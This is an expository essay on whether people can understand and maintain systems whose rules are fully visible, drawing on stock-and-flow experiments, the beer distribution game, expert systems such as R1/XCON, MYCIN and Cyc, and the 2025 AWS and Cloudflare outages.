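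The score is only a rough guide even to time, since a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation between pieces of code unexplained. Simpler measures may be worse. Scalabrino and colleagues had earlier tried 121 measures, including the number of lines, and concluded that none captured understandability.

These are also correlations, so they don't show that rewriting code to lower its score would make it faster to read. Code with many nested loops may take longer to read because it does something more difficult.

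### Stocks and flows

The rules, models and code in these experiments stayed the same while people read them, and most questions were about a single case. Many real systems also have state that builds up over time. The simplest example is a *stock*, an amount that rises with an inflow and falls with an outflow, such as the water in a bath or the money in an account.

In *Bathtub Dynamics* (2000), Booth Sweeney and Sterman gave tasks of this kind to students at MIT's business school. Students saw a graph of the water flowing into and out of a bath and had to draw the amount of water in it over time. Suppose the bath starts with 100 litres and drains at 50 litres a minute, while the tap supplies 75 litres a minute for four minutes and then 25 for the next four. The bath gains 25 litres a minute until it reaches its peak of 200, when the flow from the tap drops, and then loses 25 a minute until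 it is back to 100.

Working out how much water is in a tub from its inflow and outflow takes only addition and subtraction, and nothing is hidden. Booth Sweeney and Sterman still found that highly educated students had a poor grasp of stocks, flows and delays. A common mistake is to draw a stock that looks like its inflow, so that the amount of water jumps up and down with the tap.

Some errors may come from the questions instead. In *Balancing Bathtubs in Math Class*, Jensen (2005) divided such tasks into their component skills and tested first-semester engineering students on each. The results largely matched what she expected from the school mathematics curriculum, but many students misunderstood some of the questions. A wrong drawing could mean that someone can't reason about accumulation, can't read the graph, or misunderstood the question.

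### The beer distribution game

Delays and other people make stocks much harder to manage. In the beer distribution game, which MIT developed to teach management students, the four players are a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Customers buy beer from the retailer, and the retailer, wholesaler and distributor each order from the next player in the chain. Each week, players receive deliveries, fill the orders they have received and decide how much to order. An unsold case costs 50 cents a week, and a case that a player owes but can't supply costs $1 a week. The team tries to keep its total cost as low as possible.

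Each player starts with 12 cases, and four cases move along every stage of the chain each week. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks, then eight a week for the rest of the game.

Suppose the retailer's orders take four weeks to arrive and the wholesaler can always fill them. The table compares two retailers who both aim for 12 cases in stock and expect to sell eight a week. Anna orders eight cases plus however many she is short of 12. She forgets about beer already on its way, but Ben counts it. Negative numbers are cases owed to customers.

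| Week | Anna receives | Anna's stock after sales | Anna orders | Ben receives | Ben's stock after sales | Ben orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | −4 | 24 | 4 | −4 | 8 |
| 9 | 12 | 0 | 20 | 24 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 16 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 11 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 12 | 24 | 36 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
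| 13 | 20 | 48 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 14 | 12 | 52 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 8 |

In week 5, Ben works out that he needs 32 cases for the next four weeks' sales and 12 to keep. He has eight in stock and 12 on the way, so he orders 24. After that he only has to replace what he sells. Anna tries to make up the same shortage again every week until her orders start to arrive, and ends up with more than four times as much beer as she wants. Over these ten weeks, her costs are $92 and Ben's are $46.

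Anna's wholesaler sees her orders rise from four to 24 and then stop, although customers have been buying eight cases every week. A wholesaler with Anna's habit would respond to her first three large orders by ordering 20, 36 and 56 cases. The wholesaler would also run out of beer, so Anna's deliveries would be late and she would probably order even more.

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) analysed 11 games played by 44 business students and executives, chosen from 48 games because the players had kept accurate records. The pattern was similar to Anna's, though less extreme at the start of the chain. Customers never bought more than eight cases a week, but the highest weekly order averaged 15 cases for retailers, 19 for wholesalers, 27 for distributors and 32 for factories.

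The average team's costs were $2,028. They were $204 in Sterman's computer simulation, in which all four players used the same simple ordering rule with the best settings he could find and had no more information than the human players.

He then fitted that rule to each player's orders. On average, players took account of only about a third of the beer they had already ordered, and only five of the 44 took account of more than two-thirds. The fitted rule explained 71% of the variation in the average player's orders. Someone with a model of the whole chain could therefore predict the players' orders quite well, even though the players couldn't control the chain themselves.

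### How much of the difficulty was missing information

The beer game is only a partial test of glass-box reading. Players knew the rules, but only retailers saw what customers bought. Players were not supposed to talk to each other, though they could glance at each other's stock. The system also included the four players' ordering policies, and no player could see the others' policies.

After each game, Sterman asked players to draw what customers had ordered. Most drew a large rise, to between 12 and 40 cases a week, followed by a fall. When he showed them the true figures, many were shocked and some did not believe him. A boom and bust in demand was a reasonable guess for a factory manager who had seen only the distributor's orders.

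Retailers didn't have this reason to misjudge demand, yet their costs were still about eight times those of the simulated retailer. Other players probably caused some of the difference, because a retailer can't avoid a shortage when its wholesaler has run out.

Other experiments provide better evidence that missing information isn't the whole explanation. *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) describes an experiment in which people working alone, with perfect information and no time limit, made investment decisions for a simulated economy. They too created large cycles and paid too little attention to what they had already ordered.

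In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*, Croson and Donohue (2006) ran two experiments based on the beer game. In the first, they told all players how likely each level of customer demand was and removed the usual business reasons for uneven orders. Orders still swung. In the second, players could see everybody's stock, which reduced the swings somewhat but didn't eliminate them.

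Disclosure helped, but people still had to work out how the delays and orders would interact. The records make every game traceable, and the main cause of the swings is simple to state. Players keep ordering because they forget what is on its way, but most of them didn't realize this while they were playing.

### Whether the tasks measure prediction or understanding

Most of these tasks measure how well people can predict a system's output. A person can work out what a program will return, or what price a model will predict, by following the system's steps one at a time, without knowing why the rules are as they are or what would have changed the result.

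Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe a study by Kasto and colleagues, who compared several complexity measures with students' answers in a first-year programming exam. Some measures, including cyclomatic complexity, were related to how well students traced code by hand, but none was clearly related to how well they explained in plain English what the code did. A measure that predicts how hard code is to trace may therefore not predict how hard its purpose is to understand.

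Lage's what-if questions come closer to testing understanding, since they ask whether a change would alter the result. But the researchers supplied the change, so a participant could answer just by applying the rules twice, to the old facts and to the new ones, and comparing the two predictions. This might explain why the questions took longer. A refused applicant usually has to find a change that would get her accepted, which is harder, as the proofs about explaining combined models also suggest.

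The flat-price experiments show that people can predict a model well without understanding where it fails. Participants who knew that each bathroom added $350,000 could work out the model's price for the three-bathroom flat, but many didn't object to that price. In the beer game, by contrast, a player who has learned why orders swing may still be unable to predict how many cases the factory will order in week 20.

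### From small experiments to large systems

The main strength of the flat-price experiments is that they randomly assigned who saw the weights. The researchers can therefore attribute the difference in people's estimates to the display rather than to some people being better at valuing property. Case histories of large systems can rarely separate causes this clearly. Sterman's 11 games are weaker in this respect because he didn't compare them with games without delays, so his claim about delays depends on how well his fitted rule and simulations match what players did.

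These experiments are limited by the size of the material people read. The longest decision set had ten lines, the largest price model had eight weights, and in nine of the ten code studies the typical piece had a cognitive complexity of four or less. The experiments can show that one way of presenting rules is harder than another at this size, but not whether the difference grows, shrinks or reverses with 10,000 rules. Naming a concept made a short decision set slower to read, but it could easily save time in a system that uses that concept 500 times.

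Participants also had much less help than people who maintain real systems. They mostly worked alone, for minutes or hours, on something they had never seen. A professional team can run the program, search its text, test a change and ask whoever wrote it. Teams can also divide up the reading, though they then have to combine what they know. Nobody was responsible for the whole supply chain in the beer game, where each person understood one part of it.

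Practice might also help, but Sterman thought experience alone might teach players little, because they blamed their results on customers and so tried to forecast demand better instead of changing how they ordered. A typical session in his sample lasted 90 minutes, which is too short to test this. Ben's method takes a few minutes to explain, and a simple spreadsheet could apply it every week.

To test the effect of scale directly, researchers would need to give comparable teams systems of different sizes, built from equally clear rules, and let them work with their usual tools for months. They would also need to vary how strongly the rules affect each other, because a price list and a supply chain with the same number of rules are very different to read. Even 20 teams of five working for six months would take 50 person-years, more than twice the effort of the original seL4 proof.

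## Expert systems that grew to thousands of rules

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on that scale, but the history of *expert systems* comes fairly close. An expert system is a program that applies a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, most of them short enough for the specialist to read. Companies and universities built many of these programs in the 1970s and 1980s, and engineers kept a few running for years as the number of rules grew.

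### How a rule-based system runs

An ordinary program carries out its instructions in an order that the programmer chose. In many expert systems, the rules have no fixed order. The program keeps a list of current facts, called its *working memory*, and repeats a cycle:

1. *Matching*: it finds every rule whose conditions fit the current facts.
2. *Conflict resolution*: if several rules match, it chooses one by a general policy.
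3. *Firing*: it carries out the chosen rule's actions, which usually add, change or delete facts.

The program stops when no rule matches or when an action halts it. A common policy for resolving conflicts is to prefer special cases. If one rule uses all the facts that another uses and some extra ones, the first rule fires.

Suppose a warehouse has four rules:

1. If an item is unpacked, pack it in a cardboard box.
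2. If an item is unpacked and fragile, pack it in a padded box.
3. If an item is packed, send it by the ordinary van.
4. If an item is packed and in a padded box, send it by the careful van.

Packing an item changes its status from "unpacked" to "packed", and sending it changes the status to "sent". A marble bust, which is fragile and heavy, goes into a padded box under rule 2 and leaves by the careful van under rule 4.

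Padded boxes keep splitting under heavy items, so the manager adds a fifth rule: if an item is unpacked, fragile and heavy, pack it in a wooden crate.

| | Rules that match the unpacked bust | Rule that fires | Rules that match the packed bust | Rule that fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With four rules | 1, 2 | 2 (padded box) | 3, 4 | 4 (careful van) |
| With five rules | 1, 2, 5 | 5 (crate) | 3 | 3 (ordinary van) |

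The bust now travels by the ordinary van, although nobody has changed the rules about vans. Whoever wrote rule 4 treated a padded box as a sign that an item was fragile, which worked until rule 5 was added. A log would show the cause immediately, but to foresee the mistake, the manager would have had to look for every rule that mentions padded boxes.

Because the system prefers special cases, a reader also can't tell when a rule applies by reading that rule alone. Rule 1 seems to cover every unpacked item, but rules 2 and 5 are exceptions to it. In a rule list, exceptions come before the rule they limit, but here they could be anywhere.

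### R1's first 772 rules

R1 is one of the best-documented expert systems. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began it in December 1978 for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital's customers could combine about 420 components in a VAX-11/780 computer. R1 checked each order, added missing parts and produced diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine.

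McDermott (1980) prints some of R1's 772 rules in plain English. One puts an available power supply in the space reserved for it. Another does the same for a particular kind of adaptor, but also installs a regulator that the adaptor needs. If both match, the second fires because it is more specific. Someone who had read only the first rule would wrongly conclude that such adaptors get no regulator.

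R1 had some protection against surprises like the one in the warehouse. McDermott divided the work into subtasks, which he called contexts, and gave each rule two conditions that kept it from firing outside its context. Apart from 106 rules that only produced the output, R1's rules belonged to 84 contexts of about eight rules each. A reviewer would therefore have about 2,400 pairs to check within contexts, compared with 221,000 overall.

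But rules could still affect each other across contexts through working memory, as the packing rules affect the choice of van. McDermott notes that the facts one rule adds usually help satisfy many others, in many different contexts. He considered it "more or less impossible" to determine exactly how many rules could fire directly after a given rule, because he would have had to trace every possible order. He estimated that the average was at least two, the average in 20 sample runs, and at most eight, because of the contexts.

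Those runs fired an average of about 1,050 rules each and took two and a half minutes of computer time. Nearly a third of the configuration rules never fired in any run. Many of R1's rules dealt with exceptions, so testers could process many typical orders without learning whether those rules were right.

In late 1979, six experts examined 50 of R1's configurations, spending one to two hours on each. They found 12 errors in its knowledge, which the developers corrected. R1 then configured more than 300 orders, and all but nine of the configurations were acceptable. The experts judged R1 by its output, much as a black-box tester would, although every rule was open to inspection.

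### From 772 rules to 6,200

McDermott concluded that refining and extending a system of this kind is "quite easy". When an expert spotted a mistake, McDermott found the rule responsible and asked the expert what he would have done instead and how he would have known to do it. McDermott could often fix the mistake by copying the rule and adding a condition to the copy. Side effects were rare and usually stayed within one context.

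He needed this method because the experts couldn't list the exceptions in advance. They told him he had all the relevant knowledge, then looked at R1's output and asked how it could have done that. The missing conditions usually seemed obvious once someone explained them.

Digital began using R1 regularly in January 1980, according to McDermott's *The Formative Years*, and later called it XCON. By 1984, according to an article by McDermott and Judith Bachant, it had about 3,300 rules and could configure all the systems that Digital sold in significant numbers.

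Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 12 changed rules every working day. They describe XCON's performance as satisfactory but report that the system was becoming harder to change. A Middlesex University course page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, also describes a system that worked well, with 80,000 orders processed by 1986 and 95–98% accuracy, but gives no source for these figures.

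McDermott's easy way of extending R1, copying a rule and adding a condition, may have contributed to the later difficulty. Each copy is an exception to the original rule, but the original does not mention it. After several rounds of copying, an engineer who wants to change the ordinary case has to find all the copies and decide which need the same change.

### RIME

Digital responded by developing a rule language called RIME, short for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit", and rewriting XCON in it. RIME gives each rule a stated role in a standard procedure. Some rules propose next steps, others reject unsuitable ones, and others choose among those that remain or carry out the chosen step.

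In the warehouse, one group of rules would propose cardboard boxes, padded boxes and crates. A second group would reject cardboard for fragile items, and padded boxes for items that are both fragile and heavy. A reader could find out why the bust didn't go in a padded box from the second group, instead of inferring it from the number of conditions in each rule. But the bust would still leave by the wrong van, because RIME's structure can't show that somebody used "padded box" to mean "fragile".

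It is hard to tell how much RIME helped. Soloway and colleagues assessed its potential while the new version was still being written, so they had no long-term results to report. In 1989, Virginia Barker and Dennis O'Connor of Digital reported that the company's configuration programs together had about 17,500 rules, around 40% of which changed each year. Digital evidently kept a very large rule base up to date, but without a version of XCON that continued under the old method, we can't separate RIME's contribution from that of the people Digital assigned to the work.

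### The reasons missing from MYCIN's rules

MYCIN was a much smaller system, with roughly 500 rules. Researchers at Stanford University developed it in the 1970s to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. It worked backwards, starting with a possible conclusion and looking for rules that would support it. If it needed a fact that no rule could supply, it prompted the doctor for it. The doctor could ask why the fact was needed, and MYCIN would display the rule it was trying to apply.

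William Clancey joined the project in January 1975. By April he had written an essay about why one of its simplest rules was so hard to understand, as he recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993). The rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under seven.

MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to children left out the reason, which is that the drug can permanently stain developing teeth. A reader who doesn't know this can't tell when to break the rule. If a child has a deadly infection and no other drug will work, treating the infection matters more than avoiding stains. The reader also can't tell what evidence should change the rule. In 2018, the American Academy of Pediatrics accepted short courses of doxycycline, a related drug, for children of any age, because studies had not found that it visibly stained their teeth. An engineer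 who knew the reason for MYCIN's rule would see that this finding was relevant to it.

In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1981) drew on his attempt to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He found that the rules left out their medical justification and the reasons for their order and form. One rule about meningitis, for example, applies to patients who are over 17 and alcoholic. MYCIN tests these conditions in order, so if the patient is five, it stops before asking whether the patient is an alcoholic. The age condition mainly prevents a silly question, but it looks the same as a medical fact about meningitis.

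Moving the age condition to the end of the rule wouldn't change the rule's logical meaning, but MYCIN would start asking about alcoholism in small children. An editor who mistook the condition for a medical fact might also copy it into other rules where it doesn't belong.

Wallis and Shortliffe describe a similar gap in a rule for treating serious *Pseudomonas* infections. The rule recommends two drugs together but doesn't mention that each makes the other more effective. Someone who didn't know this might drop one to simplify the treatment.

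MYCIN was therefore traceable but not fully understandable. It could list the rules that led to a recommendation but couldn't give the reasons for those rules. Clancey later built a new version, NEOMYCIN, which separated the strategy for asking questions from the medical facts.

Clancey also came to expect less of the written reason for a rule. In the 1970s, he and his colleagues regarded it as objective documentation of why the rule is correct. By 1993, he thought of it as a record, made after the fact, that helps people interpret why somebody wrote the rule and improve it later.

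### Cyc

The largest attempt to encode knowledge by hand is probably Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Expert systems tended to fail in silly ways outside their specialty because they lacked common sense. Lenat wanted to supply it by writing down what everybody knows, such as that people are awake when they eat. In 1986 he estimated that this would take at least 250,000 rules. By the time he died in 2023, Cyc had about 30 million assertions and had taken some 2,000 person-years of work, according to a 2025 history of the project by Yuxi Liu. Many of these assertions are simple facts, so the total isn't comparable with XCON's count of rules.

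*Deep Learning*, the 2016 textbook by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, retells an early mistake by Cyc that shows how sensible assertions can combine badly. Cyc had a story about a man called Fred who was shaving with an electric razor, and it also had the information that people have no electrical parts. It treated "Fred while shaving" as a single thing that included the razor, found a contradiction, and asked whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving. Anyone who sees these steps can quickly find the fault, but it would have been hard to predict from reading the assertions separately.

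Lenat's team divided Cyc's assertions into contexts called microtheories, each meant to be consistent within itself but not necessarily with the others. Vampires can exist in the microtheory for *Dracula* without existing in the one for biology. This limits the damage a new assertion can do, but a reader can't judge whether an assertion is right without knowing which microtheory it belongs to.

In 2023 Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended Cyc as a source of reasoning that people can audit, and proposed combining it with language models. They pointed out that Cyc can support an answer with a step-by-step argument that traces back to particular assertions. Cyc is enormous, so this is good evidence that a system's answers can remain traceable as it grows. However, an editor can't use the argument for one answer to see which other answers a change would affect.

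Critics have mostly questioned what Cyc can do, not whether people can read its rules. When the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited in 1994 with a long list of everyday questions, he found large gaps in its knowledge. Liu concludes that the project failed in its aim of reaching general intelligence. In 2015 Marcus himself, writing with Ernest Davis, noted that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. Most of Cyc is private, so outsiders can't easily check how hard it is to maintain. Because of this secrecy, which Burrell counts as a form of opacity, we don't know whether Cyc's rules stayed readable as their number grew.

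### Why large rule bases became hard to change

MYCIN was smaller than R1 was at the start, yet it had rules that were hard to understand, so the number of rules may not fully explain XCON's troubles. The effect of extra rules also depends on where they are added. If XCON had grown to 6,200 rules by adding new contexts of eight rules each, an engineer changing one rule would still have had only seven other rules in the same context to check. With its original 84 contexts, the engineer would have had more than 70 to check. Effects that cross contexts would add to both figures.

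Hidden ordering and unstated purposes seem to me a better explanation of why reading the rules wasn't enough.

*Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, by Yen, Juang and MacGregor, argues that most rules are hard to understand and modify because nobody has properly specified what they are for. Clancey's findings at Stanford and the thinking behind RIME at Digital suggest a similar explanation. However, all three groups were also proposing new methods to solve this problem, so they had some incentive to emphasise it.

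Digital's products also changed constantly. In a paper about a later configuration program at AT&T, Wright (1993) calls keeping the rules current and consistent R1's most serious drawback. The paper cites an estimate that 40–50% of R1's product knowledge changed each year. This explains why the maintenance was so expensive, but frequent changes are a serious problem mainly when each one can affect other rules. A shop can change half the prices on a long price list every year without losing track of them, because changing one price doesn't affect the others.

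Staff turnover probably plays a similar role. McDermott wrote the first version of R1 after experts had taught him for five or six days, and Digital's staff later had to maintain rules they hadn't written. Clancey was also a newcomer when the tetracycline rule puzzled him. People who were present when a colleague wrote a rule may remember the reason for it, so failing to record the reason does the most harm after they leave. There seem to be no published figures on how many of XCON's maintainers left, or on whether newer staff made more mistakes.

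At Digital, the rules multiplied, the products changed and the staff grew during the same years, so we can't determine from XCON's history how much each contributed. Digital's maintenance records might have helped, if they included how long each change took, how many rules were in its context and whether the engineer had written the original rule. One case, the tetracycline rule, is still enough to show that a person can read a rule without being able to explain it or change it safely.

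Case histories are much weaker evidence about how often large rule bases become hard to maintain. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes its program as one of very few rule-based expert systems that had gone into operation. Systems that became unmanageable early may never have been put into operation, and engineers whose rules stayed easy to maintain had less reason to write about maintenance.

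## Defects and outages in large software systems

Software companies usually log each reported defect along with the changes that corrected it. Researchers can therefore count how many defects arise from interactions between the parts of a large system, which they can't do from the histories of expert systems.

### Defects that span several components

Newman's finding that defects spanning several components needed over 20 times as many changes as other defects comes from the records of a single system, with more than 20 million lines of code and over 17 years of history. These defects were also six to eight times as likely as others to persist into a later development phase or release. Li, in *Characterizing and Diagnosing Architectural Degeneration of Software Systems from Defect Perspective*, reports the same pattern across six releases of this system.

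The definition accounts for some of the factor of 20, because a defect that spans three components will usually need at least three changes. But it doesn't account for most of the factor unless the typical such defect spanned close to 20 components. The records also don't show how hard each change was, and twenty one-word corrections may take less time than one difficult correction.

Over 80% of these defects were in 20% of the components. Li found something similar in a second commercial system, with over 1.5 million lines of code, where a few components contributed much more than the rest to the design's degradation over successive releases. A team that knows which components these are may not have to read everything with equal care.

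A single failure can also have causes in several places. Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova (2009) often found this in the two large case studies they report in *Common Trends in Software Fault and Failure Data*. Someone who reads only the component where such a failure appears will miss some of its causes.

Programmers spend much of their day reading code, even when nothing has failed. In *Measuring Program Comprehension*, Xin Xia and colleagues (2018) logged 3,148 working hours from 78 professional developers and classified about 58% of that time as spent understanding programs. They didn't aim to compare small systems with large ones, so the figure can't show that the share rises with size.

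### Systems that fail only together

Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Fail through the Cracks*, studied failures that arise between cloud systems rather than inside one of them. They tested how data passes between Spark and Hive, two widely used programs for handling large datasets, to show that testers could find such problems in advance. They found 15 new discrepancies.

*Cross-System Interaction Failures* (Xu and Sun, 2024) gives a small example. Spark checks the size of a file before reading it. If the file is compressed, the reported size is −1, probably to signal that the real size is unknown, and the check fails. Using a special value for "unknown" and checking that sizes make sense are both ordinary conventions, but Spark and the program that reports the size fail together because nobody settled what a size of −1 means.

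Xu and Sun argue that such problems grow as companies split their software into many small services. Each service gets simpler, but the interactions between services become more complex and varied. They also point out that few formal descriptions of the interfaces between these systems exist. Parnas's case for modules depends on stated interfaces, so small services can lack much of the benefit of modularity even if each one is easy to read.

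### How much it takes to reproduce a failure

Some of the best evidence that large systems remain readable comes from Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*. They randomly sampled 198 severe failures from the public records of five systems that store or process data across many computers. For each failure, two researchers separately studied the user's report, the developers' discussion, the logs and the code. They also reproduced 73 of the failures.

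| Finding | Share of the 198 failures |
|---|---|
| Three computers or fewer are enough to reproduce it | 98% |
| Three events or fewer are enough to trigger it | 90% |
| The log records every event that triggered it | 84% |
| A small automated test can reproduce it | 77% |
| The same events in the same order always cause it | 74% |

Most of these failures occurred on large clusters that had been running for a long time, yet an investigator could recreate nearly all of them on a desk. In one, a storage system called HDFS failed to make a backup copy of a user's data:

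1. A user uploads a block of data. One machine stores it as version 100, and the coordinator puts version 100 on its list of blocks that still need a second copy.
2. The user adds to the block. The machine changes its version number to 101, but the coordinator's list still has 100.
3. A second machine joins, so the coordinator orders the first machine to send it version 100. The first machine has only version 101 and refuses.

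The coordinator resends the command and the machine keeps rejecting it, so the data stays on a single machine. The failure is easy to follow, and the fix is to update the list when the block changes.

Finding the same three events in advance is much harder. The order of events mattered in 88% of the failures that needed more than one, and many events had to be specific, such as a write to one particular block. If testers can choose from 1,000 such events, there are a billion ordered sequences of three. Trying them all at one per second would take about 32 years. NP-complete problems have a similar gap between checking an answer and finding one.

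Searching the logs after a failure also takes time. Yuan and colleagues reproduced failures with as little activity as possible, and the median failure still produced 824 log messages, excluding startup and shutdown messages. *Enhancing Failure Propagation Analysis in Cloud Computing Systems* (2019) identifies the volume of messages as one obstacle for analysts. Another is that distributed systems can behave differently from run to run, which makes it hard to separate the effects of a fault from ordinary variation.

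The most damaging failures had simple causes. Of the 198 failures, 48 stopped most or all users from working normally, and in 92% of these the software had detected a minor error and then handled it wrongly. The error-handling code was sometimes empty, or contained only a log entry and a "TODO" note. Unfinished code of this kind brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines. Yuan and colleagues estimate that simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught the faults behind 58% of the 48 failures, even if the testers didn't understand the overall design.

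This supports Newman's view that poor engineering causes much of the trouble. A reviewer could have found the error by reading only those few lines, without considering how thousands of machines interact.

However, Yuan and colleagues chose failures that developers had confirmed and resolved with a patch or a change of settings. Failures that nobody could explain would rarely have been included, so the figures of 84% and 77% are probably too high for failures in general.

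### Amazon Web Services in October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers, storage and software. Late on 19 October 2025, programs lost their connection to DynamoDB, an AWS database service, in the Northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, and so do outside companies. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging app Signal was down for hours.

The fault was in software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that translates names into the numerical addresses computers use. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a component called the Planner decides which addresses each name should lead to, and three components called Enactors apply its plans.

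| Rule | Why it is sensible alone |
|---|---|
| The Planner regularly issues a new plan. | Machines fail and capacity grows, so the addresses need frequent updates. |
| Three Enactors in separate locations work independently. | If one stops, the others carry on. |
| Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one already in force. | An old plan shouldn't replace a newer one. |
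| If another Enactor is busy with a name, an Enactor keeps trying until it can update that name. | No name misses its update. |
| After finishing a plan, an Enactor deletes much older plans. | Old plans would otherwise pile up. |

AWS doesn't spell out the reasons for retrying and deleting, but these are the obvious ones. With invented plan numbers, the rules combined as follows:

1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is the newest and starts to apply it, but has to retry several names and falls far behind.
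2. The Planner issues many more plans. Enactor B takes plan 150 and quickly applies it to every name.
3. B finishes and begins deleting old plans. At the same time, A reaches DynamoDB's main name and replaces plan 150 with plan 100. A's check is long out of date by now.
4. B deletes plan 100 because it is so much older than plan 150. The main name was using plan 100, so it loses all its addresses.
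5. With the active plan gone, no Enactor can apply another plan, and engineers have to repair the records by hand.

Changes that would have prevented this are easy to identify. An Enactor could repeat its check immediately before each update, or the clean-up could skip any plan in use.

The one-time check is arguably sensible on its own, since it would be safe with a single Enactor. It becomes dangerous only because other Enactors change the same records between the check and the action. A careful reviewer might still have objected, because programmers have long known that it is risky to check something and act on the result later. But to see the danger here, the reviewer would have to know about the other Enactors and imagine an unusually long delay.

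The number of possible orderings makes this harder. Two Enactors taking ten steps each can interleave them in 184,756 ways, and three can do so in more than five trillion. Model checkers can search many orderings together, and Amazon's engineers had already used one on another part of DynamoDB. Chris Newcombe and colleagues reported in 2015 that it found a bug that took at least 35 steps to appear. Software can sometimes predict a failure of this kind if somebody first writes a model that includes the rules involved.

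### Overloads that outlast their trigger

Engineers restored DynamoDB's addresses after two hours and 37 minutes, but AWS says the whole event ended almost 12 hours after that. Other rules caused most of this delay.

One AWS program keeps a *lease* on each physical server, which it renews every few minutes by checking the server's state. AWS won't start new virtual machines on a server without a lease, because it can't be sure of the server's state. The checks rely on DynamoDB, so leases expired throughout the outage. When DynamoDB recovered, the program tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. Many attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

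Suppose the program can set up 100 leases a minute and an attempt expires after ten minutes. If 10,000 servers are waiting, only the first 1,000 get leases in time. The other 9,000 attempts expire and new ones join the queue behind them, so the program spends its time on expired attempts. If engineers empty the queue and admit only 1,000 servers at a time, all 10,000 can have leases in 100 minutes.

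AWS's engineers had no established procedure for this situation and tried several other remedies before doing much the same. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the machines that ran the program, which cleared the machines' queues. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examines failures like this one, which continue after their trigger has gone. It collects 22 cases at 11 organisations from public incident reports, and attributes at least four of AWS's 15 major outages in the preceding decade to such failures. Public reports may over-represent them, since an overload that clears when its trigger goes is less likely to become a long outage. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) describes a tool that searches for these failures before they happen.

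Metastable failures depend on a system's state as well as its rules. At 2:24 a.m. the rules for leases were the same as they had been the day before, when the program handled the work easily, but now there was a queue of servers without leases. An engineer who had read every rule would also have needed to know how long the queue was and how fast the program could work through it.

The queue left AWS with a backlog of network settings to send to new virtual machines, so some machines started before their settings arrived. Automatic health checks on the network's load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic, failed even though the equipment was working. The system removed equipment from service, restored it after the next successful check, and removed it again. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic removals, and the connection errors stopped.

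A rule that removes faulty equipment makes sense only if the test for faults is reliable. *Gray Failure*, a paper on large cloud systems, describes cases where a system's own checks detect no fault even though the programs that use it are having problems.

### Cloudflare in November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and protects them from attacks. On 18 November 2025, a large share of its traffic began to fail. Cloudflare (2025) traces the failure to a file used by its bot-detection software. The file lists *features*, the traits of a visit that a machine-learning model uses to judge whether the visitor is a bot. The fault was in ordinary code around the model, not in the model itself.

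| Rule | Why it is sensible alone |
|---|---|
| Database users can see the details of all tables they have access to. | Engineers can control access more precisely, so one user's bad query is less likely to affect others. |
| To build the file, a query lists the columns of a table with a certain name, without specifying a database. | Only one database was visible to the query when somebody wrote it. |
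| A new file goes to every machine in the network every few minutes. | Attackers change their tactics quickly. |
| The bot software reserves memory for at most 200 features. | Reserving memory in advance is faster and stops the program from using too much. The file normally has about 60 features. |

At 11:05 UTC, engineers began introducing the new visibility rule. The query now found a second set of columns in another database, so the file it generated contained duplicates and exceeded 200 features. The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed as a result.

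The crash itself is hard to defend, because the program correctly detected that the file was too large, but its code treated that error as impossible. Yuan and colleagues found the same kind of mistake behind 92% of the worst failures they studied. If the program had kept using the previous file, most visitors might not have noticed a problem.

Machines running the older version stayed up but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots also turned away many real people.

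Cloudflare's explanation has a gap. The company says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives 120, which is well under the limit. Either the number of features more than tripled, or the file gained entries beyond the duplicates of those 60. Outsiders can't tell which from the published account.

### Why the diagnosis took two hours

Cloudflare introduced the change gradually as a standard precaution, but the gradual rollout hid the cause. The query ran every five minutes on one part of the database. If that part already had the new rule, the query produced a bad file, and otherwise it produced a good one. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again. This is unusual for an internal error, so the team suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, happened to go down at the same time, and some engineers took this as further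 evidence of an attack.

The table gives the main intervals in both outages.

| Fault | Time until engineers found it | Time until they had repaired it |
|---|---|---|
| AWS: missing DynamoDB addresses | 50 minutes | 2 hours 37 minutes |
| AWS: overloaded lease program | not given | 3 hours 3 minutes |
| AWS: false alarms from health checks | 1 hour 22 minutes | 4 hours 6 minutes |
| Cloudflare: oversized file | 2 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 2 minutes |

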